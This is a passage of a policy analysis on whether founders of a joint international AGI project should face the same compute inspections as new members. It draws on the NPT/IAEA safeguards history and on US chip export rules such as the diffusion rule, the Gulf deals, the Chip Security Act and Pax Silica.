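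Inspectors will also be scarce, especially at first, which is a reason to start with the largest data centres. Most of those are in the United States. One visit to Colossus 2 covers as much computing power as visits to 17 sites like Batam. Supporters of one-sided checks could say that inspectors shouldn't waste time on trusted countries, but skipping the United States would mean skipping most of the largest sites. Visits alone wouldn't be enough, even in the United States, because the sixty or so giant sites in Liang's report account for only about 27% of the world's computing power. Inspectors would need chip records and usage logs for much of the rest.

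Cheating by the United States could also become dangerous sooner than cheating by a typical entrant. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a secret programme in a typical entrant would start years behind, giving inspectors several chances to find it, while an American programme would start at the front. If the United States left the project, it could take the strongest national AI industry and most of the world's chips with it, and members that had given up their own programmes would have few ways to respond.

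This should worry the other founders as much as the entrants, since Britain and Japan would have made the same promise as Estmark. If the founders exempted themselves as a group, they would give up their protection against one another.

An entrant could shorten its delay by stealing the project's model. If Estmark did this, it would skip the training run, and 20,000 chips might be enough to run many copies. The project would therefore have to guard the weights against entrants as well as the host.

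### Better algorithms make small holders more dangerous

A model's capability depends on the training methods and data as well as the amount of computing power used to train it. As developers improve their methods and data, they can reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues note that the capability developers can get from a given amount of computing power rises quickly over time, though they don't commit to a rate.

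Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much in three years. Estmark could then train it on its 20,000 hidden chips in six months instead of four years, without buying more chips. Estmark could already train a less ambitious model. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Estmark's chips could perform in under a week.

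Large holders benefit from the same improvements. In three years, the United States would need only 12,500 chips for a run that takes 100,000 today, and it would still have vastly more chips than Estmark. If the members fear that a cheat will overtake the project, they should still worry mostly about the largest founders. But if any model above a certain capability would be dangerous, perhaps because it could help to make a biological weapon or automate AI research, Estmark could be a threat even if it were far behind the leader. Over time, more and more entrants would have enough chips to train such a model.

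That is a good reason to tighten the checks on entrants, but it does not excuse founders from their own. Each time the required computing power halves, the number of chips that members can safely overlook halves too. After one year, a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 5,000. If the American stock grew 2.6-fold in the same year, inspectors could miss only one American chip in about 15,000. They probably could not count that precisely, so they would have to rely increasingly on records of what the chips were doing.

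## Why did states accept nuclear inspections that the nuclear powers escaped?

Almost every government has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty does not require the five to accept inspections, and inspectors largely leave them alone.

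The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted states that already had nuclear weapons from the inspections it required of other members, whether or not they had founded it. France and China received the exemption even though they joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts, so the treaty is still the closest precedent for one-sided verification. Unequal inspection clearly didn't keep many states out, since the treaty has 191 parties, but it made the inspections harder to strengthen later.

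### What the treaty asks of non-nuclear states

Nuclear inspections began as a condition of sale. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how countries that exported reactors and uranium made buyers promise to use them peacefully, and how some exporters sent their own inspectors to check. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over this work. Its checks, known as safeguards, at first covered only particular reactors, fuel or equipment, so a buyer could legally have other nuclear material that nobody inspected.

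The NPT closed this gap for non-nuclear states. Each one declares all its nuclear material, gives the IAEA the design of every nuclear facility, and keeps running accounts of the material. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and install seals and cameras. They try to detect whether a state has removed enough material for one weapon, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If the plutonium has already been separated from spent fuel, they aim to do so within a month.

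The IAEA can report a state whose nuclear material has gone to "purposes unknown", without proving that it went into a bomb. AI inspectors could similarly report an undeclared data centre. The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection at a place the state never declared, though it has to consult the state first.

### Johnson's promise

*LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) recounts that while diplomats were negotiating the treaty in the 1960s, a number of non-nuclear states complained that it would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. An operator that has to stop work for a stocktaking, or show foreign inspectors a new process, is worse off than a competitor that doesn't. Inspection was still unresolved in August 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank.

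That year President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking other countries to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once the treaty's safeguards took effect, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance".

Even on paper, this was much less than reciprocal verification, because the exception covered the weapons programme, the part of the American nuclear industry that other countries had most reason to fear. But it was a good answer to the complaint that governments were actually making. A foreign fuel producer had less reason to object to inspections if inspectors could also visit its American competitor's plant.

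Non-nuclear states also won limits on the inspections they would face. The treaty requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. Nearly 50 governments then spent 82 meetings working out a model agreement, which they finished in March 1971. It confines routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. These limits probably did as much as Johnson's promise to reassure industry, but they also weakened the inspections. In 1991, after the Gulf War, Iraq was found to have a large secret weapons programme with no obvious link to the sites that inspectors had been visiting.

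### How voluntary offers work

All five nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA. Under these agreements, each state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The state can later remove material from a listed facility or withdraw the facility. Carlson and colleagues write that the arrangement was meant to give inspectors practice at the kinds of plant they had to check elsewhere, and to make the nuclear powers feel a little of the burden that inspections placed on others.

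Under such an agreement, the imaginary founder Farland could list its project data centre for inspection in January, withdraw it in July and let its defence ministry take over some of the chips in August. None of this would break the inspection rules. Other members might find the withdrawal suspicious, but inspectors would have no right to investigate it.

According to Hibbs, the American and British agreements come close to what Johnson promised, at least in theory, while the other three are narrower. The five countries also differ in what they accept under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The table shows these differences and the facilities that Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026) lists for 2024.

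| Country | Scope of the voluntary offer | Wider access under its Additional Protocol | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All nuclear activities without direct national security significance | Similar to that in non-nuclear states | 1 storage site |
| United Kingdom | All nuclear material, with national security exceptions | Limited | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites |
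| France | Narrower | Limited | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant |
| China | Narrower | None | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant |
| Russia | Narrower | None | 1 storage site |

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ten facilities under safeguards in total. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, also had ten, and India, another non-member, had sixteen. The United States made one of the broadest offers of inspection but had only one storage site under safeguards. An AI coalition could repeat this pattern if its founders accepted inspection in principle but nobody provided the inspectors. New members would need to look at how many visits the founders received as well as what the agreement allowed.

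The visits that do take place involve real inspection work. France had 17 facilities open to regular inspection in 2024, and the IAEA chose three, where its inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 working days. The British nuclear regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections. But the IAEA's conclusions cover only the material at the selected facilities, so it could conclude nothing about most nuclear sites in the five countries. It found that the material it did cover had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allows.

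Nuclear powers have accepted some inspections because a supplier or customer insisted. Russia required IAEA safeguards at one of the two enrichment plants it supplied to China. Some of the plutonium in France and Britain came under safeguards because foreign customers' contracts required it. A founder that buys chip-making machines from another member might likewise have to accept inspection as a condition of the sale.

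France has also accepted much fuller checks from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which inspects all French facilities with civilian nuclear material and did the same in Britain until Britain left. So a nuclear power can open its whole civilian industry to foreign inspectors, though France had helped to set up and run Euratom, which also inspected France's neighbours and competitors.

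### Was it too expensive to inspect the nuclear powers?

Hibbs gives cost as the main reason for the small number of inspections. In 1996, the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering all nuclear material in the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would require inspectors to spend 35,000 working days a year at about 875 locations. That was more than four times the 8,200 days then needed for the IAEA's whole inspection system.

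The estimate includes three countries besides the five nuclear powers and isn't limited to civilian material. But soon after 1993, the IAEA calculated that safeguarding the five powers' civilian industries alone would cost more than twice the annual safeguards budget.

These multiples look large partly because the IAEA's budget is so small. In 2013, people in Vienna told Hibbs that verifying a ban on producing material for weapons might cost three times the safeguards budget, or over $300 million a year. That is about a tenth of the price of Estmark's 100,000 declared chips. Countries that maintain nuclear arsenals could have paid for this if they had wanted to.

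The nuclear powers had little reason to accept inspections, which would have shown so little. If a country is allowed to make bombs at one site, confirming that a nearby power station isn't helping make them proves almost nothing. Hibbs thinks the inspections would be more useful if they covered every civilian site, because they could then show that no material was moving to the military. Their value would be beyond dispute if the nuclear powers agreed to stop producing material for weapons, since inspectors would then have a promise to verify.

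The cost argument is weaker for AI, because the founders of a joint AGI project would have promised not to train the largest models on their own. Inspections of their data centres would test that promise from the first day. Inspectors might still be expensive, but unlike the nuclear powers, which could make weapons at uninspected sites, the founders would not be free to train such models elsewhere.

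The non-nuclear states didn't want to pay either. Many developing countries have very little nuclear material to inspect, and were reluctant for the IAEA to spend much more on safeguards anywhere. Carlson and colleagues report that when money was short, the IAEA usually cut inspections in the nuclear powers first. In the twelve years to 2009, it added inspections there only when it saw a specific benefit or a member offered to pay. The United States, for example, paid for inspectors to watch it dilute highly enriched uranium. Some governments worry that such payments make the IAEA less independent. One member of its board argued in 2013 that the agency should pay its staff entirely from its own budget.

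### What persuaded the others to sign?

An inspected state benefits even if nobody inspects the nuclear powers, because inspectors also visit its neighbours. Carlson (2018), in *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards*, argues that without verification, even states strongly opposed to nuclear weapons might have wanted the option of building them, in case others were doing so. Many governments were considering nuclear weapons before the treaty, and some stayed interested until the inspection system was well established. A government that fears its neighbour more than it fears the United States can benefit from one-sided inspections.

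Estmark might reason the same way about another entrant with a large chip industry. But if Estmark mainly feared a secret programme in Farland, inspecting other entrants would do little to reassure it.

Some non-nuclear states also had a nuclear-armed ally. According to the European Leadership Network (2026), the United States, Britain, France and their NATO partners argue that promises to defend allies have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states in the Global South reject this defence of nuclear deterrence. The promises can explain why a country like Japan felt able to forgo nuclear weapons, but most members of the treaty have no such protection, so they must have had other reasons.

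Access to technology gave a much wider group of states a reason to accept inspections. A country that wanted a foreign reactor or uranium often had to let inspectors check them, whether or not it joined the treaty. According to a United Nations record of a later meeting, the treaty's members extended this principle in 1995, agreeing that suppliers should sell nuclear fuel or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. By then a non-nuclear state would have found it difficult to import nuclear technology without accepting inspections.

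These benefits are hard to separate from pressure. A supplier that offers reactors to states that sign the treaty is also threatening to withhold them from states that don't, and an ally's protection can work the same way. The two superpowers agreed on the treaty, so a reluctant government couldn't easily play one off against the other.

Johnson's offer may also have persuaded some states to accept inspections. The nuclear powers evidently thought such offers could help, since the preambles to all five voluntary offer agreements give wider acceptance of safeguards as their purpose. Johnson's offer probably mattered most to the states that had complained about unfair competition, but no one can know which of them would have refused inspections without it.

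Members stayed in the treaty even though the nuclear powers did not keep their offer in full. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By then they had had plenty of time to notice how few inspections the nuclear powers received. BASIC (2026), a British research group on nuclear policy, says the non-nuclear states wanted "permanence with accountability" in return. They were giving up some of their leverage, so they asked for better ways to hold the nuclear powers to their commitments.

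The inequality caused the nuclear powers more trouble later, when they needed the states that had accepted inspections to agree to stricter checks. An AI founder who overlooked this could cynically promise equal treatment to get entrants to sign, expecting few of them to leave when the founder was never inspected.

### The Additional Protocol and its holdouts

Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that inspecting only the sites a government declared was not enough. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear work and access to more places, to help them find undeclared activities. The board could not impose it on states that had already signed safeguards agreements, so each had to accept it separately.

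Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with one in force, out of 191 with some kind of safeguards agreement. Carlson (2026), in *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, reports that 55 of the 65 non-nuclear states with nuclear facilities (about 85%) have accepted it. But progress has almost stopped. In 2018 Carlson had counted 53 out of 62 on a similar definition, which is also about 85%.

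The holdouts include Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Syria and Iran, some of which are among the countries that most worry inspectors and neighbours. Iran applied the protocol provisionally but stopped after President Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. The IAEA can conclude much less about a country without a protocol. For 2024, it concluded that declared material had remained in peaceful use in 31 states that had full safeguards but no protocol. It could not conclude that these states had no secret material.

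Brazil and Egypt say that the protocol is voluntary and that they won't accept it until the nuclear powers meet their obligation to disarm. In 2010, the treaty's members agreed that safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved". Brazil takes this to mean that it need not accept stricter inspections before then.

The passage is weak support for that position. It most naturally means that the nuclear powers will have to accept full inspections when they give up their weapons, and it doesn't tell other states to wait until then. The same conferences repeatedly encouraged states to adopt the protocol. But Brazil is right that the treaty doesn't require it. The nuclear powers also have little standing to insist on it. China and Russia have accepted protocols without the extra access, and Russia agrees with Brazil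 that signing one should remain voluntary.

Carlson replied in 2018 that governments shouldn't treat the protocol as a bargaining chip. Disarmament depends on it, because no nuclear power will give up its last weapons if it suspects that other states are secretly building their own. A state that refuses the best available inspections also raises doubts about its intentions. This is a strong argument for accepting the protocol, although Brazil and Egypt would give up one of their few means of pressing for disarmament.

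Carlson also notes that no state with an additional protocol had been caught in a serious violation of its safeguards duties. This record is weaker evidence for the protocol than it seems, because the violations by Iraq and North Korea came to light before the protocol existed, and a government that plans to cheat has a reason not to sign.

Objections to the exemptions come from states that accept the inspections as well as from holdouts. Indonesia has a protocol in force and has met its requirements, but in 2025 it complained that exempting any nuclear material or facilities was incompatible with the protocol's purpose.

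The nuclear powers have also made exceptions for favoured partners. In 2009 the United States required the United Arab Emirates to accept the Additional Protocol and forgo uranium enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation. The recent US agreement with Saudi Arabia apparently requires neither. Carlson fears that this will make it harder to persuade Iran to accept stricter checks. If AI founders controlled inspections, new members would have to worry that the founders would give other new members special deals as well as exempt themselves.

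### Do states resent the inspections or the weapons?

The complaint about unequal inspections has persisted. In a 2025 working paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, which represents many developing countries, insisted that voluntary measures must not become legal duties. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the group also used the paper to call on the nuclear powers to accept full safeguards.

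Hibbs thinks most non-nuclear states care far more about disarmament than about inspections of the nuclear powers. They accepted a treaty in which five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith about giving them up. More than half a century later, all five still have them. Hibbs doubts that opening more American or Russian power stations to inspectors would win over states withholding support for other measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests.

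The treaty's 2026 review conference fits this judgement. It ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes arguments over Iran, Ukraine, nuclear testing, weapons stationed in allied countries and the slow pace of disarmament, but none over the unequal inspection of the nuclear powers. The most important obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused.

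The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) writes that non-nuclear states were obviously frustrated by deletions that many of them blamed on lobbying by the nuclear powers. Afterwards Ireland issued a statement for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, saying they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers, given how much other states had shown.

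The language on inspections became weaker too. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) compares the successive drafts. The first described full safeguards plus the Additional Protocol as the "enhanced verification standard" for any non-nuclear state that had accepted both. Later drafts dropped this description, although the IAEA's members had adopted almost the same words in 2025. The final draft called the protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision", though it still encouraged every state to sign.

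The two grievances are different but affect the same negotiations. Brazil and Egypt are angry mainly about the weapons, and they express it by refusing inspections. Both could still refuse even if the nuclear powers opened every civilian site to inspectors.

For a joint AGI project, the equivalent of disarmament would be whatever the founders had promised about sharing the technology or limiting their own use of it. If they broke that promise, new members might refuse stricter checks on their chips even though the founders accepted the same ones, because reciprocal verification would remove only one of the possible complaints.

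The Iranian dispute also raises the question of what states gain by cooperating with inspectors. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment facilities in June 2025, and the next month Iran passed a law to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Although the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties, Iran and several other states stressed at the conference that two nuclear-armed countries had bombed facilities under international safeguards. A new member that opened its data centres to inspectors would want some assurance that their reports wouldn't be used to choose targets.

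### Where the comparison breaks down

By 1968 all five nuclear powers had tested bombs, and other governments could not take those weapons away by signing the treaty or refusing it. The founders of a joint AGI project would be asking others to accept an inequality that doesn't exist yet and that the agreement itself might create. A state with a serious AI industry would therefore have good reason to demand more than Johnson offered. The nuclear case would be a closer guide if the founders built AGI first and admitted new members later, when refusing to join could no longer prevent the founders' lead.

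The nuclear powers were also rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other from the start, and later inspected each other's missile sites under separate treaties. A non-nuclear state had no part in these checks, but it could expect each superpower to resist the other's ambitions. MIRI's plan for a council of the United States and China would create a somewhat similar balance. Forethought's plan wouldn't unless China joined, because its founders are the United States and its allies.

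Johnson's security exception would also be much harder to apply to AI. Weapons plants and power stations are usually separate buildings, so a government can open its power stations to inspectors and keep its weapons plants closed. But the same data centre can serve a bank and an air force on the same day. If founders could exclude every site with national security significance, they might exclude most of the chips that worried other countries.

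Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate in a nuclear trade deal than in an AI one. A supplier can sell reactor fuel that would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. But a general AI model that helps a country's scientists develop medicines might also help its military plan cyberattacks. It would therefore be risky for the founders of an AGI project to reward new members for accepting inspections by giving them unrestricted use of the technology. A restricted version might not be enough to make one-sided checks worthwhile for new members.

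The IAEA can keep looking for 8 kilograms of plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, but AI inspectors would have to look for ever smaller numbers of chips as better training methods halved the computing needed each year. Founders might therefore need entrants to accept stricter checks every few years. The nuclear powers have asked for only one major extension of inspectors' rights since the treaty took effect, and almost thirty years later about one in seven of the non-nuclear states with nuclear facilities still hasn't accepted it.

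## How have governments reacted to tracking of exported chips only?

The United States already applies a kind of one-sided verification when it sells AI chips. Some foreign buyers have to report on their chips and accept American security rules, while chips inside the United States face no similar checks. But these are conditions of trade. A buyer gets hardware but no vote in a joint project or share in its model, and doesn't promise to stop training large models of its own.

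A government that only imports chips loses little if an American company secretly trains a larger model in Texas, so one-sided checks are easier for it to accept. A government that gives up its own AGI programme needs to know whether the founders are keeping the same promise. If governments resent one-sided checks as customers, they would probably resent them more as members, because a member would have more to lose. For the same reason, their acceptance as customers is weaker evidence of how they would react as members.

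### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, whose companies could buy advanced chips almost freely. The third contained China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy almost none. The second contained all other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states.

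Most large sales to a second-tier country would have counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. With that many chips, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 19 months under the earlier assumptions. The imaginary entrant Estmark, which declared 100,000 chips, would have needed twice the basic cap.

A company could exceed the cap if the US government approved it as a "validated end user". It would then have to meet American standards for physical and computer security, report regularly on its chips, and let American officials visit its data centres. These duties are similar to the checks that founders might require of new members.

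The rule also required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States if they wanted general permission to build abroad. This would have kept more chips in the only country where the rule required no inspections.

The United States had briefly planned to collect declarations at home. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and size of any computing cluster above a threshold, initially set at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, a week after the diffusion rule came out.

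### What did the second tier object to?

The European Commission objected to the diffusion rule the day it was announced. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was no security risk. Poland, a NATO ally in the rule's second tier, also protested. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that the UAE, India and Singapore disliked the idea that the United States had to keep them at least a generation behind the most advanced AI.

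These complaints were mainly about the caps and the ranking. Inspections drew much less public criticism, perhaps because only companies that wanted to exceed the caps would have faced them. An AI coalition could make the same mistake by giving entrants a lower rank as well as stricter checks, since governments might then refuse inspections they would otherwise have tolerated.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. The department said the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". So the US government cited other countries' resentment as a reason to drop a one-sided system.

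It had other reasons, however. Nvidia and other American companies had lobbied against the rule, and the new administration wanted to sell more American technology abroad. The objections are also limited evidence, because the rule ended before any second-tier government had to choose between admitting American inspectors and going without chips.

The Trump administration turned to deals with individual governments and a programme to export packages of American AI technology. According to the Atlantic Council, foreign companies appeared to be ineligible to join the programme as suppliers, although some American firms had recommended including trusted foreign ones.

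### What did the Gulf states accept?

The UAE reached its own agreement with the United States on 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department's announcement. The agreement included plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary arrangement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That is ten times the number of H100s the basic cap would have allowed over almost three years, and the newer chips are more powerful.

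In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the chips. American companies would operate much of the campus. The UAE also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet American security and reporting requirements. The same week, Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States and raised its promised investment there to almost $1 trillion.

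The announced terms required the United States to supply technology but not to accept any matching checks. Neither Gulf state gained a right to count chips in American data centres or read their logs. The data centres promised in the United States would match those in the UAE only in size, and the UAE would pay for both.

This is good evidence that a government can accept one-sided checks if it gets enough in return. The UAE disliked its place in the second tier in January, but agreed to American security conditions in May, when they came with far more chips and a special partnership. It was still just as dependent on American suppliers, so it seems to have agreed because the offer was better.

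But the UAE was an unusually attractive customer. It could offer cheap energy, a lot of money and quick construction, so it could bargain for terms that a poorer country might never get. G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so it had already given up its main alternative supplier by the time of the larger deal.

Malaysia accepted a smaller burden in July 2025, when it began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of American AI chips. The rule mainly served American policy, but Malaysian officials ran the checks, which probably made them easier to accept than visits by American inspectors. The government also had good reason to cooperate, since Washington suspected that smugglers were sending chips through Malaysia and was considering tighter limits on sales there.

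### Would the Chip Security Act cover American chips?

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling, especially to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. Within a year of that version becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer "to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

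The requirement therefore doesn't cover a chip that stays in the United States, even if a foreign company owns it. It would cover an American company's chip in Indonesia if the company exported it after the requirement took effect. Tracking only chips abroad would leave out most of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the American share.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose how to track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips. The department would need only one of these mechanisms, so a country might have to admit auditors or might see only extra paperwork. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could give those inspected time to remove incriminating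 items before the auditors arrived. Random visits would be harder to evade, but foreign governments would probably find them more intrusive.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia had already built optional location software by December 2025. The technical obstacles therefore look smaller than the association suggested, although an optional tool doesn't have to withstand a government trying to fake a chip's location.

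On 3 December 2026, the bill was not yet law but was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. That day, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China.

A rule that starts tracking chips when their export is declared could miss those smuggled out of the United States. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Some of the accused had allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who gave false information about the customers, then relabelled the chips in American warehouses. Leaving out American chips makes some sense if the only aim is to catch smugglers abroad, since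 the US government can already investigate companies on its own territory. But domestic records would help the United States enforce its own restrictions, even if it had no interest in reassuring anyone else.

### Why did China summon Nvidia?

China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also asked the company for documents.

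Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors for remote control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, saying the chips had no kill switches or spyware. He argued that a secret switch would help hackers, and contrasted it with tools such as lost-phone finders, which owners choose to use.

China published no evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't require remote shutdown. A chip can report its location without being able to obey a command to stop. But without access to the maker's designs and software, a buyer would find it hard to confirm that a tracked chip can't also be shut down remotely. If the maker can update that software, the buyer also has to trust that a later version won't add remote shutdown.

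Chinese officials could also find AI researchers, including Belfield and Scher et al., openly discussing such switches. Their ideas were for international agreements, but a Chinese data centre that needed Washington's permission to run could be shut off in much the same way.

The regulator may have had other motives. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that the US government would let it resume H20 sales. In August, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chip. That helped Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which China already wanted to promote. Security worries and industrial policy both gave China a reason to oppose the H20, so we can't tell from the summons how much it would object to tracking alone.

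China could risk objecting because it had chips of its own, though Huawei's were weaker and in short supply. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it also had a significant number of smuggled American chips. China feared a strategic rival's control over its computing power. The UAE depends at least as heavily on American chips and would be just as exposed to a remote switch, but it has little reason to expect the United States to use one against it.

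### Are the duties in Pax Silica equal?

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI needs. It is closer to a club than the Gulf deals are, but it doesn't build AI or restrict its members' training runs. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, after the coalition's June 2026 summit.

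On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. India, Singapore and the UAE had objected to their treatment under the diffusion rule. By then the United States was offering them a place among its partners, and the Atlantic Council describes "concierge" help for members that want to buy American AI products.

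The declaration applies to all ten signatories in the same words. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illegal transfer, and to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems from disruption or hostile control. They also agreed to strengthen enforcement of their national policies and form five working groups. The text describes each country's security as "strengthened by the vigilance of all".

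On paper, the duties apply to the United States too, but they are light for every member. The declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The published accounts don't mention any right to inspect another member. Each country promises to enforce its own rules, and because the United States has by far the most extensive rules on who may buy AI chips, this leaves most of the American advantage in place.

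In a related project, the US State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would check cargo, beginning in Panama. The system would compare shipping and customs records, verify shipments cryptographically, and give qualifying cargo faster processing. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the State Department might later extend it to other countries, but hadn't confirmed that anyone had won the contract or started work. Customs decisions would still depend on national law. Panama might accept the system for the faster trade, but it would have to settle who could see its companies' records.

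The declaration was loosely worded, but 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some EU states still feared the American rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days of the first ten signatories. The Dutch have more leverage than most buyers because the United States needs ASML's machines.

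#### An exception for American sales to China

Critics think the United States has already exempted itself from the restraint it asks of its partners. On 8 December 2025, four days before Pax Silica's launch, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is considerably more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. At the time, the US government was pressing its partners to coordinate their export controls.

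Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Christopher Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez's summary of this policy: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." For example, under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, at a cost to one of Europe's most important companies. The United States, however, could choose to sell a powerful chip to the same rival and collect a fee.

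The San Francisco Declaration came almost a year after the H200 decision and doesn't ban such sales, so the decision didn't break it. Defenders of the decision argue that selling American chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on them and slows the growth of Chinese competitors. That may be right, but ASML could make a similar argument about its machines. The United States can grant itself an exception, while the Netherlands would have to resist American pressure to get one.

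#### Beijing's response

China complained that the coalition was exclusive. On 16 November, when asked about the declaration, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries shouldn't form "exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). Science and Technology Daily accused the United States of building a "small circle" to blockade the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).

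Neither response included a request for reciprocal inspections or a seat in Pax Silica. China, which promotes its own international AI organisation, objected to a group of other countries making rules that affected it. Equal duties among the ten signatories would not meet that objection, and might strengthen it if the members became better at enforcing restrictions on China.

### When did governments accept one-sided conditions?

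The table compares the main cases. None is a clean test, because the conditions and the rewards changed together.

| Governments | Condition | Alternative to American chips | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and other second-tier states, January 2025 | Caps, and inspections for companies that wanted more | Limited | Objected, but never had to comply |
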